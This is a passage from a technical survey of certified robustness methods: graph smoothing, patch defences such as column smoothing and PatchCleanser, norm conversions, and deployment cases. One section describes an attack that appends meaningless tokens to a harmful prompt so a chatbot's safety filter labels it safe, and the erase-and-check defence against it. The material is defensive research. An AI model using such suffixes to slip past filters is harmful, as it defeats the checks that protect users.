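Message-interception smoothing, the gray-box method of Scholten and colleagues, blocks messages at random. For each vote, it deletes every link with probability p_d and masks the features of every node with probability p_a. A message gets through only if the attacker's node is unmasked and every link on some path to the target survives. The certificate assumes that a single message is enough to change a vote, so Δ is the probability that at least one arrives. For one attacking node other than the target, it is

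Δ = [1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p_d)^|q|)] × (1 − p_a).

The product is over all paths q from the attacker to the target that have at most as many links as the network has layers, and |q| is the number of links in q. The formula is exact for networks with one or two layers. In deeper networks, paths can share links, and the formula gives an upper bound.

Suppose the system deletes half the links, so p_d = 0.5, and masks no nodes. A path of two links then survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows what happens when the attacker has more such paths.

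| Two-link paths to the target | Δ | Lead the winning class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | more than 50 points |
| 2 | 0.4375 | more than 87.5 points |
| 3 | 0.578 | impossible |

With three paths, the certificate fails even if the network gives the same answer on every copy. The formula contains several terms that could fix this:

- Deleting 70% of the links instead of half brings Δ down from 0.578 to 0.246, but the network then has to classify nodes from less than a third of the links.
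- Masking half the nodes halves Δ to 0.289, and also hides half the features that the network needs.
- A network with one layer has no two-link paths, so this attacker can't reach the target at all. But the network also learns nothing from nodes that far away.
- Removing one of the three paths from the graph brings Δ down to 0.4375 without adding any noise.

Scholten and colleagues removed links from Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, using a standard preprocessing method that keeps only connections above a chosen strength. This reduced the number of links from 15,962 to 14,606, counting each direction separately. Clean accuracy stayed at 80%, and a significantly larger share of predictions could be certified against attackers two links away. Scholten and colleagues show this gain only as a curve.

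In that experiment, the system deleted 31% of the links and masked 71% of the nodes. With these settings, an attacker with two paths has a Δ of 0.21, and one with a single path has a Δ of 0.14. Removing a path therefore lowers the necessary lead from 42 to 28 points. The certificates assume that the attacker changes nodes only after the preprocessing, so they would not hold if the attacker could influence which links the preprocessing keeps.

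If the part of the graph that affects a prediction is a tree, with no two routes between the same nodes, Δ can be computed exactly for any number of attackers. The exact value improves on the general bound when attackers' paths share a link, because the general bound treats those paths as independent. At p_d = 0.5, for example, two attackers behind the same neighbour of the target have a true Δ of 0.375, while the general bound gives 0.4375. Scholten and colleagues deleted links until the part of the graph affecting each test node was a tree, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. The gain was rather small, because the worst-case attackers are on separate branches anyway, where the general bound is nearly exact.

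Masking less in training than in certification gave better certified accuracy for a given clean accuracy. Networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour did better than one that sets the weights from each node's number of links, perhaps because random deletion changes those numbers. Leaving the target's own features unmasked also helped against attackers two links away, but it gives up any guarantee against an attacker who controls the target.

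The formula is also why these certificates need few samples. Under Gaussian smoothing, extra unanimous votes keep increasing the radius, but here Δ limits the number of attacking nodes regardless of the votes. If the system only masks nodes, for instance, p_a must exceed 0.71 to certify against two attackers and 0.93 to certify against ten. On Cora-ML, the certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 samples, which took 17 seconds. An earlier smoothing certificate for graphs used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. It also covers changes to only a few of the 2,879 features that each Cora-ML paper has.

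The method requires knowing the graph's links, since an attacker who can add links can create as many paths as needed. The smoothed network can also be less accurate on large graphs. Its clean accuracy was only 53% on a graph with 169,343 nodes.

### Noise on a random selection of nodes or pixels

Masking hides everything about a node, even if the attacker can change only a little of it, while ordinary noise is added to the whole input when the attacker may control only a few nodes or pixels. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. The method selects each node or pixel with probability p, adds noise only to the selected ones, and marks them for the classifier.

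If the attacker has changed r pixels, the system selects all of them with probability p^r. The chance that at least one changed pixel gets no noise is therefore Δ = 1 − p^r, and the certificate gives up all votes from such copies. For Gaussian noise, the certified l2 radius is

σ[Φ⁻¹((pA − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

With p = 1, the system adds noise everywhere, so Δ is zero and the formula becomes the usual σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. With p = 0.9 and the same votes, the radius is 0.73 if the attacker can change one pixel and 0.50 if the attacker can change three. If the attacker can change seven, Δ exceeds 0.5 and no radius can be certified.

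So for equal votes, leaving some pixels clean always reduces the radius. The method helps only if the clean pixels let the classifier win enough extra votes or tolerate a large enough σ to make up for this. They did so in tests on CIFAR-10 against changes to three pixels with a total length of 0.35. Noise on the whole image gave good clean accuracy but weak certificates, and masking whole pixels gave strong certificates but lower clean accuracy. The method, which combines the two, gave better trade-offs than either, as it also did on Cora-ML. Its advantage was largest when the attacker could change only a few nodes or pixels but change them a lot.

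### Outputs that depend mostly on nearby inputs

The collective certificate for graph networks relies on the attacker having to split one budget across many predictions, but it helps only if distant inputs have no influence at all on a prediction.

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extend the idea to networks in which distant inputs have some influence. Each output gets its own noise, weak on nearby inputs and strong on distant ones. If an output's class has a vote share q, its answer is safe as long as

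δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where δ₁ is the change to the first input value and σ₁ is the noise level there. Changes to inputs with strong noise hardly count.

Suppose an image has a left and a right half, with one prediction for each. For the left prediction, the noise level is 0.2 on the left half and 1.0 on the right half, and for the right prediction it is the other way round. Both predictions have 90% of the votes. An attacker can break either certificate with a change of length 0.26 to the half it predicts. Breaking both requires changing both halves, by a total length of 0.36. At a budget of 0.3, neither prediction can be certified alone, but at least one of the two must stay the same. For larger problems, a linear program finds the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates.

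This works only if the network doesn't need distant detail. Schuchardt and colleagues tested a U-Net, a common design for labelling pixels, on everyday photographs. Localized and ordinary smoothing had about the same average certified radius (0.25 and 0.24), but localized smoothing scored 52.4% on overlap between the predicted and true regions, compared with 46.3% for ordinary smoothing.

That comparison gave each pixel the same number of noisy copies. Localized smoothing divided the image into 15 cells, each with its own noise, so it processed 15 times as many images. Ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range when it could process the same total number. The U-Net evidently uses too much distant information for localized smoothing to be worth the extra computation. On the Citeseer citation graph, where a paper's neighbours are the most informative about its topic, localized smoothing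 gave better trade-offs even with the same total number of samples. In some cases its clean accuracy was more than seven points higher.

### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

An attacker can also print a patch and stick it on an object. Norm-based certificates are of little use against such patches, because turning a patch of 32 × 32 pixels from black to white changes the image by an l2 distance of 55, far beyond any radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies.

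The patch does have a weakness, since all its pixels lie close together. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use this with a method called column smoothing:

1. Keep a vertical band of the image, b pixels wide, and hide everything else.
2. Let the base classifier vote on the band.
3. Repeat this with the band at every horizontal position, continuing at the left edge when the band runs off the right.
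4. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch can change a band's vote only if it overlaps the band. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + b − 1 bands of width b. For example, if a patch of width 32 covers columns 100 to 131 and b = 19, the bands that overlap it start anywhere from column 82 to column 131, which makes 50 bands. Each of their votes could move from the winner to the runner-up, shrinking the lead by two, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands, so if only two classes get votes, the winner needs at least 163.

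The system can check all 224 bands, so the vote count is exact and the certificate is deterministic. An earlier defence kept pixels scattered at random. On handwritten digits, its best version kept 45 of 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways, so it had to estimate the votes by sampling. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block of the same size to include part of the patch. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block.

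The formula doesn't determine which shape to keep. A 19 × 19 pixel block touches the patch in only 5% of positions, compared with 22% for the bands, but it shows far less of the image. Levine and Feizi found that bands gave the best certified accuracy. On handwritten digits, the base classifier was substantially more accurate on bands than on blocks, even though the bands contained slightly fewer pixels.

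On CIFAR-10, column smoothing certified 57.6% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The previous method, which trained the network with interval bounds, certified 30.3% with a clean accuracy of 47.8% and took six times as long to train. On ImageNet, column smoothing certified only 13.9% against a 42 × 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

### Small windows and dropped tokens

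The same counting applies inside a network. If each internal feature depends on a window r pixels wide (its receptive field), a patch of width m overlaps at most m + r − 1 window positions along each side of the image. With 17-pixel windows, a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most 48 positions along each side. If the windows are as large as the image, the patch can affect every feature. *PatchGuard* and similar defences therefore use networks with small windows. Small windows also limit what each feature can recognize, and the best clean accuracy of these defences on ImageNet was about 55%.

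In column smoothing too, narrower bands reduce the necessary lead but are harder to classify. The remaining option is a base classifier that is better at recognizing objects from a narrow band. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gets one by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and spreads information gradually, so most of its computation goes to hidden pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, and every token can exchange information with every other from the first layer.

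The transformer can therefore record each token's position, drop the tokens that are completely hidden, and process only the rest. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 tokens, and a band 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. Dropping the others barely changes the accuracy.

With the same bands and training, a small vision transformer certified 31.6% of ImageNet images against a 32 × 32 patch, compared with 18.3% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. The transformer's clean accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 51.5% for the ResNet, and it processed 1,024 images in 14 seconds instead of 150.

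A better classifier also changed the best band width. With bands of 37 pixels instead of 19, a patch touches 68 of them and the winner needs a lead of more than 136 votes. Yet for a larger transformer, widening the bands barely changed the share of images certified, from 38.3% to 38.2%, and raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%. The wider bands produced enough additional correct votes to make up for the higher threshold. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the gain in clean accuracy came with a large drop in certified accuracy. Step 4 of the procedure is necessary because the formula gives the threshold but not the change in votes.

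### Masking the patch

Instead of showing the classifier a small part of the image, a defender can hide a small part and show the rest. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do this with a set of square masks, chosen so that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which mask that is. The system finds out by masking twice:

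1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority answer, leave it in place and apply every mask a second time. If all the answers now agree with the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate has a simple condition. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch can change the system's answer. The proof checks each way in which the system could return a wrong class:

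- The answers in step 1 can't all be wrong, because one mask removes the patch and leaves a correctly classified image.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks removes the patch and produces the correct answer.
- The system can't reach step 3 with a wrong majority. The mask that removes the patch would then give the correct answer as a minority answer, and this would pass step 2.

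The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a designer can use the best one available. The condition is also much easier to meet than the one for column smoothing. With six mask positions along each side of a 224 × 224 image, the masks must be 64 × 64 pixels to cover any 32 × 32 patch. Two of these masks hide at most about 16% of the image, while column smoothing with a 19-pixel band hides everything outside the band, which is more than 91% of the image.

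The designer's main choice is the number of masks. Six positions per side give 36 masks, and certifying an image means checking 666 single masks and pairs. With 12 positions per side, the masks can shrink to 48 × 48 pixels, which makes the condition easier to meet, but there are 10,440 cases to check. Ordinary prediction is faster because the system can stop after the first round if all the answers agree, which usually happens on clean images.

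The condition also implies that the classifier should be trained to recognize images with parts missing. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser's models were fine-tuned with Cutout, which hides random squares in the training images. So although the certificate works for any classifier, the published figures come from classifiers adapted to it.

The table compares the ImageNet results. The PatchCleanser figures for 1% and 3% patches come from Lyu and colleagues' comparison. The 32 × 32 patch in the earlier examples covers 2% of the pixels. Times are for 1,024 images.

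| System | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 150 s |
| *PatchGuard* | 55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 3 s |
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 150 s |
| Column smoothing, small transformer | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14 s |
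| Column smoothing, larger transformer | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 32 s |
| The same, every tenth band only | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3 s |
| PatchCleanser, transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | – |

PatchCleanser is far ahead at every patch size, and its clean accuracy is within a point of the 84.8% that the same transformer reaches without a defence. The choice of classifier explains only part of this advantage, since PatchCleanser still certified 53.0% against the 2% patch with a ResNet in place of the transformer. PatchGuard and PatchCleanser both need an estimate of the patch size, and their guarantees fail if the real patch is larger. Column smoothing needs no estimate, because the same votes give a certificate for every patch size that the winning class's lead in votes allows.

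Using every tenth band makes column smoothing ten times faster, with a small loss against 2% patches. The figures for 1% and 2% patches are identical, probably because with so few bands, both patches can touch the same number of them.

Lyu and colleagues' own method covers every patch position with several masks and needs only one round of masking. They report 75.5% certified accuracy against the 2% patch, but this figure is doubtful because their theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch often enough, without proving that the final vote is correct. In the reported setting, six masks cover each position, and when the answers disagree, the system returns a class that appears exactly six times. If a patch turned exactly six of the answers from masks that don't cover it into the same wrong class, that class would also meet this rule. The method may not be fast, since their formula gives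 1,176 masks for this setting, more than the 666 cases PatchCleanser needs with six positions per side.

Checking PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean image and its true class, so it can measure accuracy on a test set but can't certify a new photograph once the classifier is in use. *MRCert*, a paper from October 2026, addresses how to certify images that may already carry a patch.

### Erasing inserted text

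Masking also works for text. Many chatbots have a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt as harmful or safe. An attacker can add a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful prompt so that the filter labels it safe. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and others proposed a defence called erase-and-check. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
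2. Erase the last token and run it again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, and the filter's output on that version doesn't depend on the attack. The filter therefore still catches every harmful prompt that it would catch without an attack, so the certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate, however large d is. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who reword the prompt, or harmful prompts that the filter misses even without an attack.

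The number of versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker may add 20 tokens at the end, the filter runs 21 times. If the 20 tokens may form a block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it runs about 1,800 times. If the attacker may scatter just three tokens among the 100, it runs about 167,000 times.

Checking every version also raises the risk of rejecting safe prompts, because one false alarm is enough to reject a prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions, independently of each other, it would reject 19% of safe prompts after 21 checks. At 0.1%, it would reject 2%. Real errors are not independent, but some safe prompts do look harmful when cut short, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a".

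The designer should therefore reduce false alarms on shortened safe prompts without losing detections of complete harmful ones. Kumar and others compared two filters. One was Llama 2, a general language model, which they used unchanged, with instructions to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which they fine-tuned on harmful prompts and on safe prompts, including safe ones with tokens erased. The fine-tuned filter accepted more of the safe prompts and ran much faster, which matters when every prompt needs dozens of checks.

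## Comparing the routes and choosing one

Choosing between these methods means comparing results measured on different images, at different attack sizes and in different norms. Two settings, l2 attacks on ImageNet and l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, have enough published results to compare whole families of methods.

### Euclidean attacks on ImageNet

An l2 radius of 1.0 is the best one for comparing the two routes, because developers of both smoothed and Lipschitz classifiers have reported results at that radius. Carlini and colleagues, who put a diffusion model in front of an unchanged classifier, certified 54.3% of images there. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 60.1% with the same diffusion model and a smaller classifier. Jang and colleagues train only 0.9 million parameters, and they fine-tune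 only on denoised images that the classifier still recognizes, because images that the denoiser has turned into something else would teach it wrong labels.

Their main comparison leaves out *DiffSmooth*, which had certified 63.2% a year earlier with a larger fine-tuned classifier. Its developers tested 500 images and Jang and colleagues tested 1,000, so chance could explain a three-point gap. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 64% comes from only 100 images.

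| System | Parameters | Data beyond ImageNet | Runs per certificate | Guarantee | Clean | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier unchanged | 857 million | yes | 10,000 | probabilistic | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Jang and colleagues, classifier fine-tuned | 639 million | yes | 10,000 | probabilistic | 77.0% | 60.1% |
| *DiffSmooth*, classifier fine-tuned on noise | 857 million | yes | at least 10,000 | probabilistic | 79.2% | 63.2% |
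| SmoothAdv, ResNet-50 without a denoiser | 26 million | no | 100,000 | probabilistic | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| *LipNeXt* | 2 billion | no | 1 | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt certifies about a third as many images as the best smoothed systems, and its clean accuracy is more than 35 percentage points lower. But each of its certificates takes only one run of the network and can't fail by chance.

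A newer method requires an amount of computation between these extremes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives certificates from the way a pretrained model arranges its internal features. On ImageNet, the method beat the established methods it was compared with, except those that use diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

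### Why such tables are unfair

Pretraining data explain part of LipNeXt's deficit. Jang and colleagues' classifier was pretrained on about two billion captioned images, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier, the diffusion denoiser certified only 33.0% of images at radius 1.0. But SmoothAdv, like LipNeXt, used no extra data, and it certified twice as many images as LipNeXt with about one eightieth of the parameters. The LipNeXt team has left training on large sets of captioned images to future work, so nobody knows how much it would help.

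Published rows also tend to combine several systems. Jang and colleagues' ImageNet row gives the best result from three noise levels at each radius: 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5 and 39.4% at 2.0. The corresponding clean accuracies are 81.1%, 77.0%, 77.0% and 66.2%. A user has to choose one system to deploy, and the one behind the first figure, which uses σ = 0.25, can't certify anything beyond a radius of 0.80 with 10,000 copies.

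Lipschitz networks are usually compared at radius 36/255, or 0.14, and smoothed classifiers at 0.25 and above. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so the two can still be roughly compared on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certified 79.3% at 0.25, so its certified accuracy at 0.14 must lie between these figures. The best LipNeXt certified 81.7% at 0.14, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%, so the two may be about equal at that radius. At 0.42, LipNeXt certified 55.8%, while the smoothed transformer certified 65.5% even at 0.5. On ImageNet, smoothing leads at small radii too. LipNeXt certified 41.2% at 0.14, far below the 71.9% that Jang and colleagues certified with smoothing at 0.5.

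Small test sets are another problem. Certifying an image by smoothing takes so long that researchers use small samples, and a result of 60% on 500 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Noise levels also differ between papers. Shpilevskiy and colleagues used levels up to 2.0, so some of their figures have no counterpart in most other papers.

Papers can report different scores for the same method. For SmoothAdv without extra data on CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues list 73.0% at radius 0.25 and Carlini and colleagues list 67.4%, a difference larger than many published improvements. A comparison's results also depend on which methods it includes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 as the best in its comparison, but Carlini and colleagues had certified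 38.1% at that radius four years earlier.

### Converting between norms

An l2 certificate covers an l-infinity limit if its radius is at least √d times that limit, where d is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a limit of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, and a limit of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43.

This conversion requires more robustness than an l-infinity guarantee needs. A certificate with an l2 radius of 1.74 must also cover changing three values from 0 to 1, which has an l2 length of √3, or about 1.73. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 could not do that. So a smoothed classifier may resist l-infinity attacks better than its converted certificate guarantees.

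An l-infinity certificate guarantees an l2 radius of only the same size, because a change to a single value has the same size in both norms. A network certified at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 gets an l2 radius of just 8/255, or about 0.03, so certified training for l-infinity attacks is no substitute for an l2 method.

The next table applies the conversion to CIFAR-10. Smoothing papers don't report results at 0.43 or 1.74, so the table uses their figures at 0.5 as lower limits for 2/255 and their figures at 1.5 as upper limits for 8/255. LipNeXt's largest reported radius, 0.42, is just below 0.43, so its entry is an estimate. Melis and colleagues list the results for SortNet, an architecture that limits the network's sensitivity directly in the l-infinity norm.

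| System | Size | Extra data | Runs per certificate | Guarantee | Clean, 2/255 | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, from the 2026 competition | 7 layers | no | verifier, up to 1,000 s | deterministic | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues, adversarial distillation | 7 layers | no | verifier | deterministic | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
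| SortNet | – | no | 1 | deterministic | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| *LipNeXt* | 512 million parameters | generated images | 1 | deterministic | 92.7% | about 55% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 86 million parameters | no | 100,000 | probabilistic | 85.9% | at least 63.8% | – | – |
| Jang and colleagues, fine-tuned transformer | 136 million parameters | yes | 100,000 | probabilistic | 87.9% | at least 68.0% | 74.9% | at most 23.5% |
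| DRT, smoothed ensemble | – | no | 100,000 per network | probabilistic | 72.6% | at least 60.2% | 56.4% | at most 30.4% |

At 2/255, smoothing is competitive with certified training. The Wide-ResNet certified 76.7% at radius 0.25 and 63.8% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 67% at 0.43, close to MTL-IBP's 66.0%. The Wide-ResNet also has slightly higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP. The transformer did better, at 68.0%, but was tested on only 1,000 images. The choice at this attack size therefore depends mainly on how much computation each route needs and the kind of guarantee it gives.

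At 8/255, certified training gives the highest certified accuracy. To certify a radius of 1.74, a smoothed classifier needs 96% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and more than 99.97% at σ = 0.5. Even at the smaller radius of 1.5, the DRT ensemble's certified accuracy is 30.4%, below the 35.8% from certified training. Jang and colleagues' system has by far the highest clean accuracy, which may matter more to a user who expects few attacks.

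SortNet leads only in this setting. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it certified 18.2% of test images at an l-infinity limit of 1/255, while Melis and colleagues certified 28.2%. Each 64 × 64-pixel image has 12,288 values, so 1/255 again corresponds to an l2 radius of 0.43. LipNeXt certified 18.0% at almost that radius.

Full-size photographs are harder to certify. On ImageNet, covering even an l∞ perturbation of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 3.04, and Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1% of images at a radius of 3.0. Neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Melis and colleagues tested certified training on anything larger than Tiny ImageNet, so both routes lack a strong result for full-size photographs.

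### Sending each input to one of two models

If a certified classifier's clean accuracy is too low for a user, they can combine it with an ordinary classifier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust and Accurate* with ACES, which consists of a certified classifier, an accurate classifier called the core, and a selector. The selector selects the certified classifier when that classifier is confident, meaning its probabilities are concentrated on few classes, and the core otherwise.

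As in dual smoothing, separate votes certify the selector's choice and the certified classifier's answer:

1. Classify 100,000 noisy copies, and record both the class and the selector's choice for each.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on each winning vote share, allowing each bound half of the permitted error rate.
3. If the selector reliably chooses the certified classifier, return its answer with a radius calculated from the smaller of the two bounds.
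4. If the selector reliably chooses the core, return the core's answer with a radius of zero.
5. If the selector's vote is too close, return an answer only if the two classifiers agree, again with a radius of zero.

The proof requires a certificate for the selector as well as for the certified classifier. Without the selector's certificate, an attacker could alter the image so that the selector sends it to the core, even if the certified classifier's answer doesn't change. The core needs no guarantee, because the system never gives a radius for the core's answers. It can be any network, and since it runs only once per image, a large one adds little to the total computation.

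For ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 trained for smoothing with an ordinary EfficientNet-B7. A threshold sets how uncertain the certified ResNet-50 may be before the EfficientNet-B7 makes the prediction instead.

| Threshold | Images sent to the certified classifier | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
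| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 3 points. The owner can change the threshold without retraining. But the extra correct answers come from an unprotected network that a tiny change to the image may fool. At a threshold of 0.1, the system classifies 80.0% of images correctly, but it sends more than half of all images to that network.

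Carlini and colleagues' system certified 54.3% at radius 1.0 with a clean accuracy of 77.1%, so a better base classifier improves the trade-off more than routing does. The two approaches can be combined, since a denoised classifier could serve as the certified part of ACES. However, routing doesn't save time. Horváth and colleagues took about 23.8 hours on one graphics card to certify and predict 500 ImageNet images, or nearly three minutes per image.

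### Mixing the outputs of two models

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, run both classifiers on every input and average their probabilities. If g is the accurate classifier and h the robust one, the mixed classifier returns the class with the highest value of

(1 − α)g(x) + αh(x).

The proof assumes nothing about g except that its outputs lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, an attack makes g give a probability of 0 to the right class and 1 to a rival, which shifts the total by 1 − α. The answer stays the same as long as h keeps its top class ahead of every rival by at least

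(1 − α)/α

for every change within the radius. Since no lead can exceed 1, the weight α must be at least one half. With α = 0.8 the necessary lead is 0.25, and with α = 0.6 it is 0.67.

An ordinary certificate proves only that the top class stays ahead, so the robust classifier needs a stronger certificate here. If each of its probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the certified radius is

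(lead − (1 − α)/α)/(2L),

where the lead is the one on the unattacked input. For a smoothed classifier, the vote-share bounds in Cohen and colleagues' proof give a larger radius. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 5%, the radius is 0.73 for the smoothed classifier alone, 0.57 after mixing with α = 0.8, and 0.24 with α = 0.6.

When the robust classifier h leads by more than (1 − α)/α, its answer stands whatever the accurate classifier g returns. So g can correct h only on inputs where h has low confidence, which are also the inputs that ACES sends to its core. Mixing must use probabilities instead of raw scores, because raw scores have no upper limit, so g could outweigh any lead.

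### A procedure for choosing

The order of the questions matters, because the early ones rule out whole families.

1. **What can the attacker change?** For a patch, the choice is masking, as in PatchCleanser. For altered nodes in a graph or text inserted into a prompt, it is one of the methods made for those attacks. For small changes to every pixel, multiply the l-infinity limit by √d. If the result is an l2 radius at which smoothing still does well, as for 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both families remain open. If it is much larger, use certified training or a network such as SortNet.
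2. **Are the weights available?** Without them, the owner can't verify the network or fine-tune it. Smoothing and masking still work, because they need only the classifier's answers.
3. **May the owner retrain the model?** If not, a verifier is worth trying at very small attack sizes, but it only measures the robustness that the network already has. Otherwise the choice is a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. If light fine-tuning is possible, it usually improves the result. A Lipschitz network or certified training requires a new model.
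4. **What data are there?** If no existing diffusion model suits the images but the owner has labelled ones, train the classifier on noisy images instead.
5. **How fast must the answer come, and does every answer need its own certificate?** If only test images need certificates, a network from certified training answers in one run and a smoothed classifier in about 100. If every answer needs a certificate at once, choose a Lipschitz network or one that interval bounds can check.
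6. **Is a small chance of a false certificate acceptable?** At the usual error rate of 0.1%, a service that certifies a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average.

When votes are unanimous, reducing this error rate takes only modestly more noisy copies, although *LipNeXt* argues that the increase is significant. With 10,000 copies, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it exactly. At that error rate, the million-image service would issue at most about one false certificate a day. Only a user who needs a guarantee with no chance of error has to give up smoothing for this reason.

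### A vision service reached only by queries

Suppose a company sends everyday photographs to a commercial image-recognition service and worries about l2 attacks. It doesn't have the model's weights and can't retrain it, so it can't use verification, fine-tuning or Lipschitz layers. It can use a public diffusion model on its own computers to denoise noisy copies of each photograph, send the results to the service and count the answers.

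The main constraint is the number of queries. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, a certificate costs $1 with 1,000 copies and $10 with 10,000. At σ = 0.25, using 10,000 copies instead of 1,000 raises the largest possible radius from 0.62 to 0.80. A prediction from 100 copies would cost 10 cents. The company could therefore certify a few hundred test photographs to estimate certified accuracy, and use 100 copies for everyday predictions. For each prediction, it would still have to wait several seconds for 100 denoising runs on one graphics card.

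If that is too slow or expensive, the company can use a combined system instead. The proofs for ACES and mixing require no guarantee from the accurate classifier, so the service can fill that role with one query per image. The company would have to train its own certified classifier, which takes labelled images, and every certificate would come from that classifier. Mixing works even if the service returns only a label, which can be treated as a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

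### A small classifier on board a vehicle

Suppose a drone must classify each camera image within 20 milliseconds. Its maker has the weights and the training images and can retrain the model. If one run takes 2 milliseconds, only ten fit within the limit, far too few for smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster variant on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, but 20 milliseconds would be tight for any method that needs repeated runs. Brau and colleagues rule out complete verifiers for real-time use on networks of interesting size, and consider even the faster incomplete ones too slow.

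For l2 attacks, a Lipschitz network is the natural choice. AOL and BCOP layers suit it better than Cayley, LOT and block reflector layers, which still need Fourier transforms after training. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters would also avoid Fourier transforms, and its weights would take up about 128 megabytes as 16-bit numbers.

The maker should also keep the list of classes short, because Lipschitz networks have certified about twice as many images with ten ImageNet classes as with all 1,000.

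For l-infinity attacks, certified training produces a network that runs at normal speed. The maker can run the verifier on test images before the drone flies, but this doesn't certify new camera images. Interval bounds could check each image in flight with about as much computation as two more runs, although they would certify fewer images than the full verifier. SortNet needs no separate check. With either in-flight certificate, the drone can slow down or take another picture when the proved radius is too small.

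## Checking that a reported certificate holds in use

A drone that slows down when the proved radius is too small depends on that radius being correct for its onboard software. A certificate can be correct as published and still not hold for that software, so a user should check the deployed system, the proof, the arithmetic and the limits assumed for the attacker.

### Is the deployed system the certified one?

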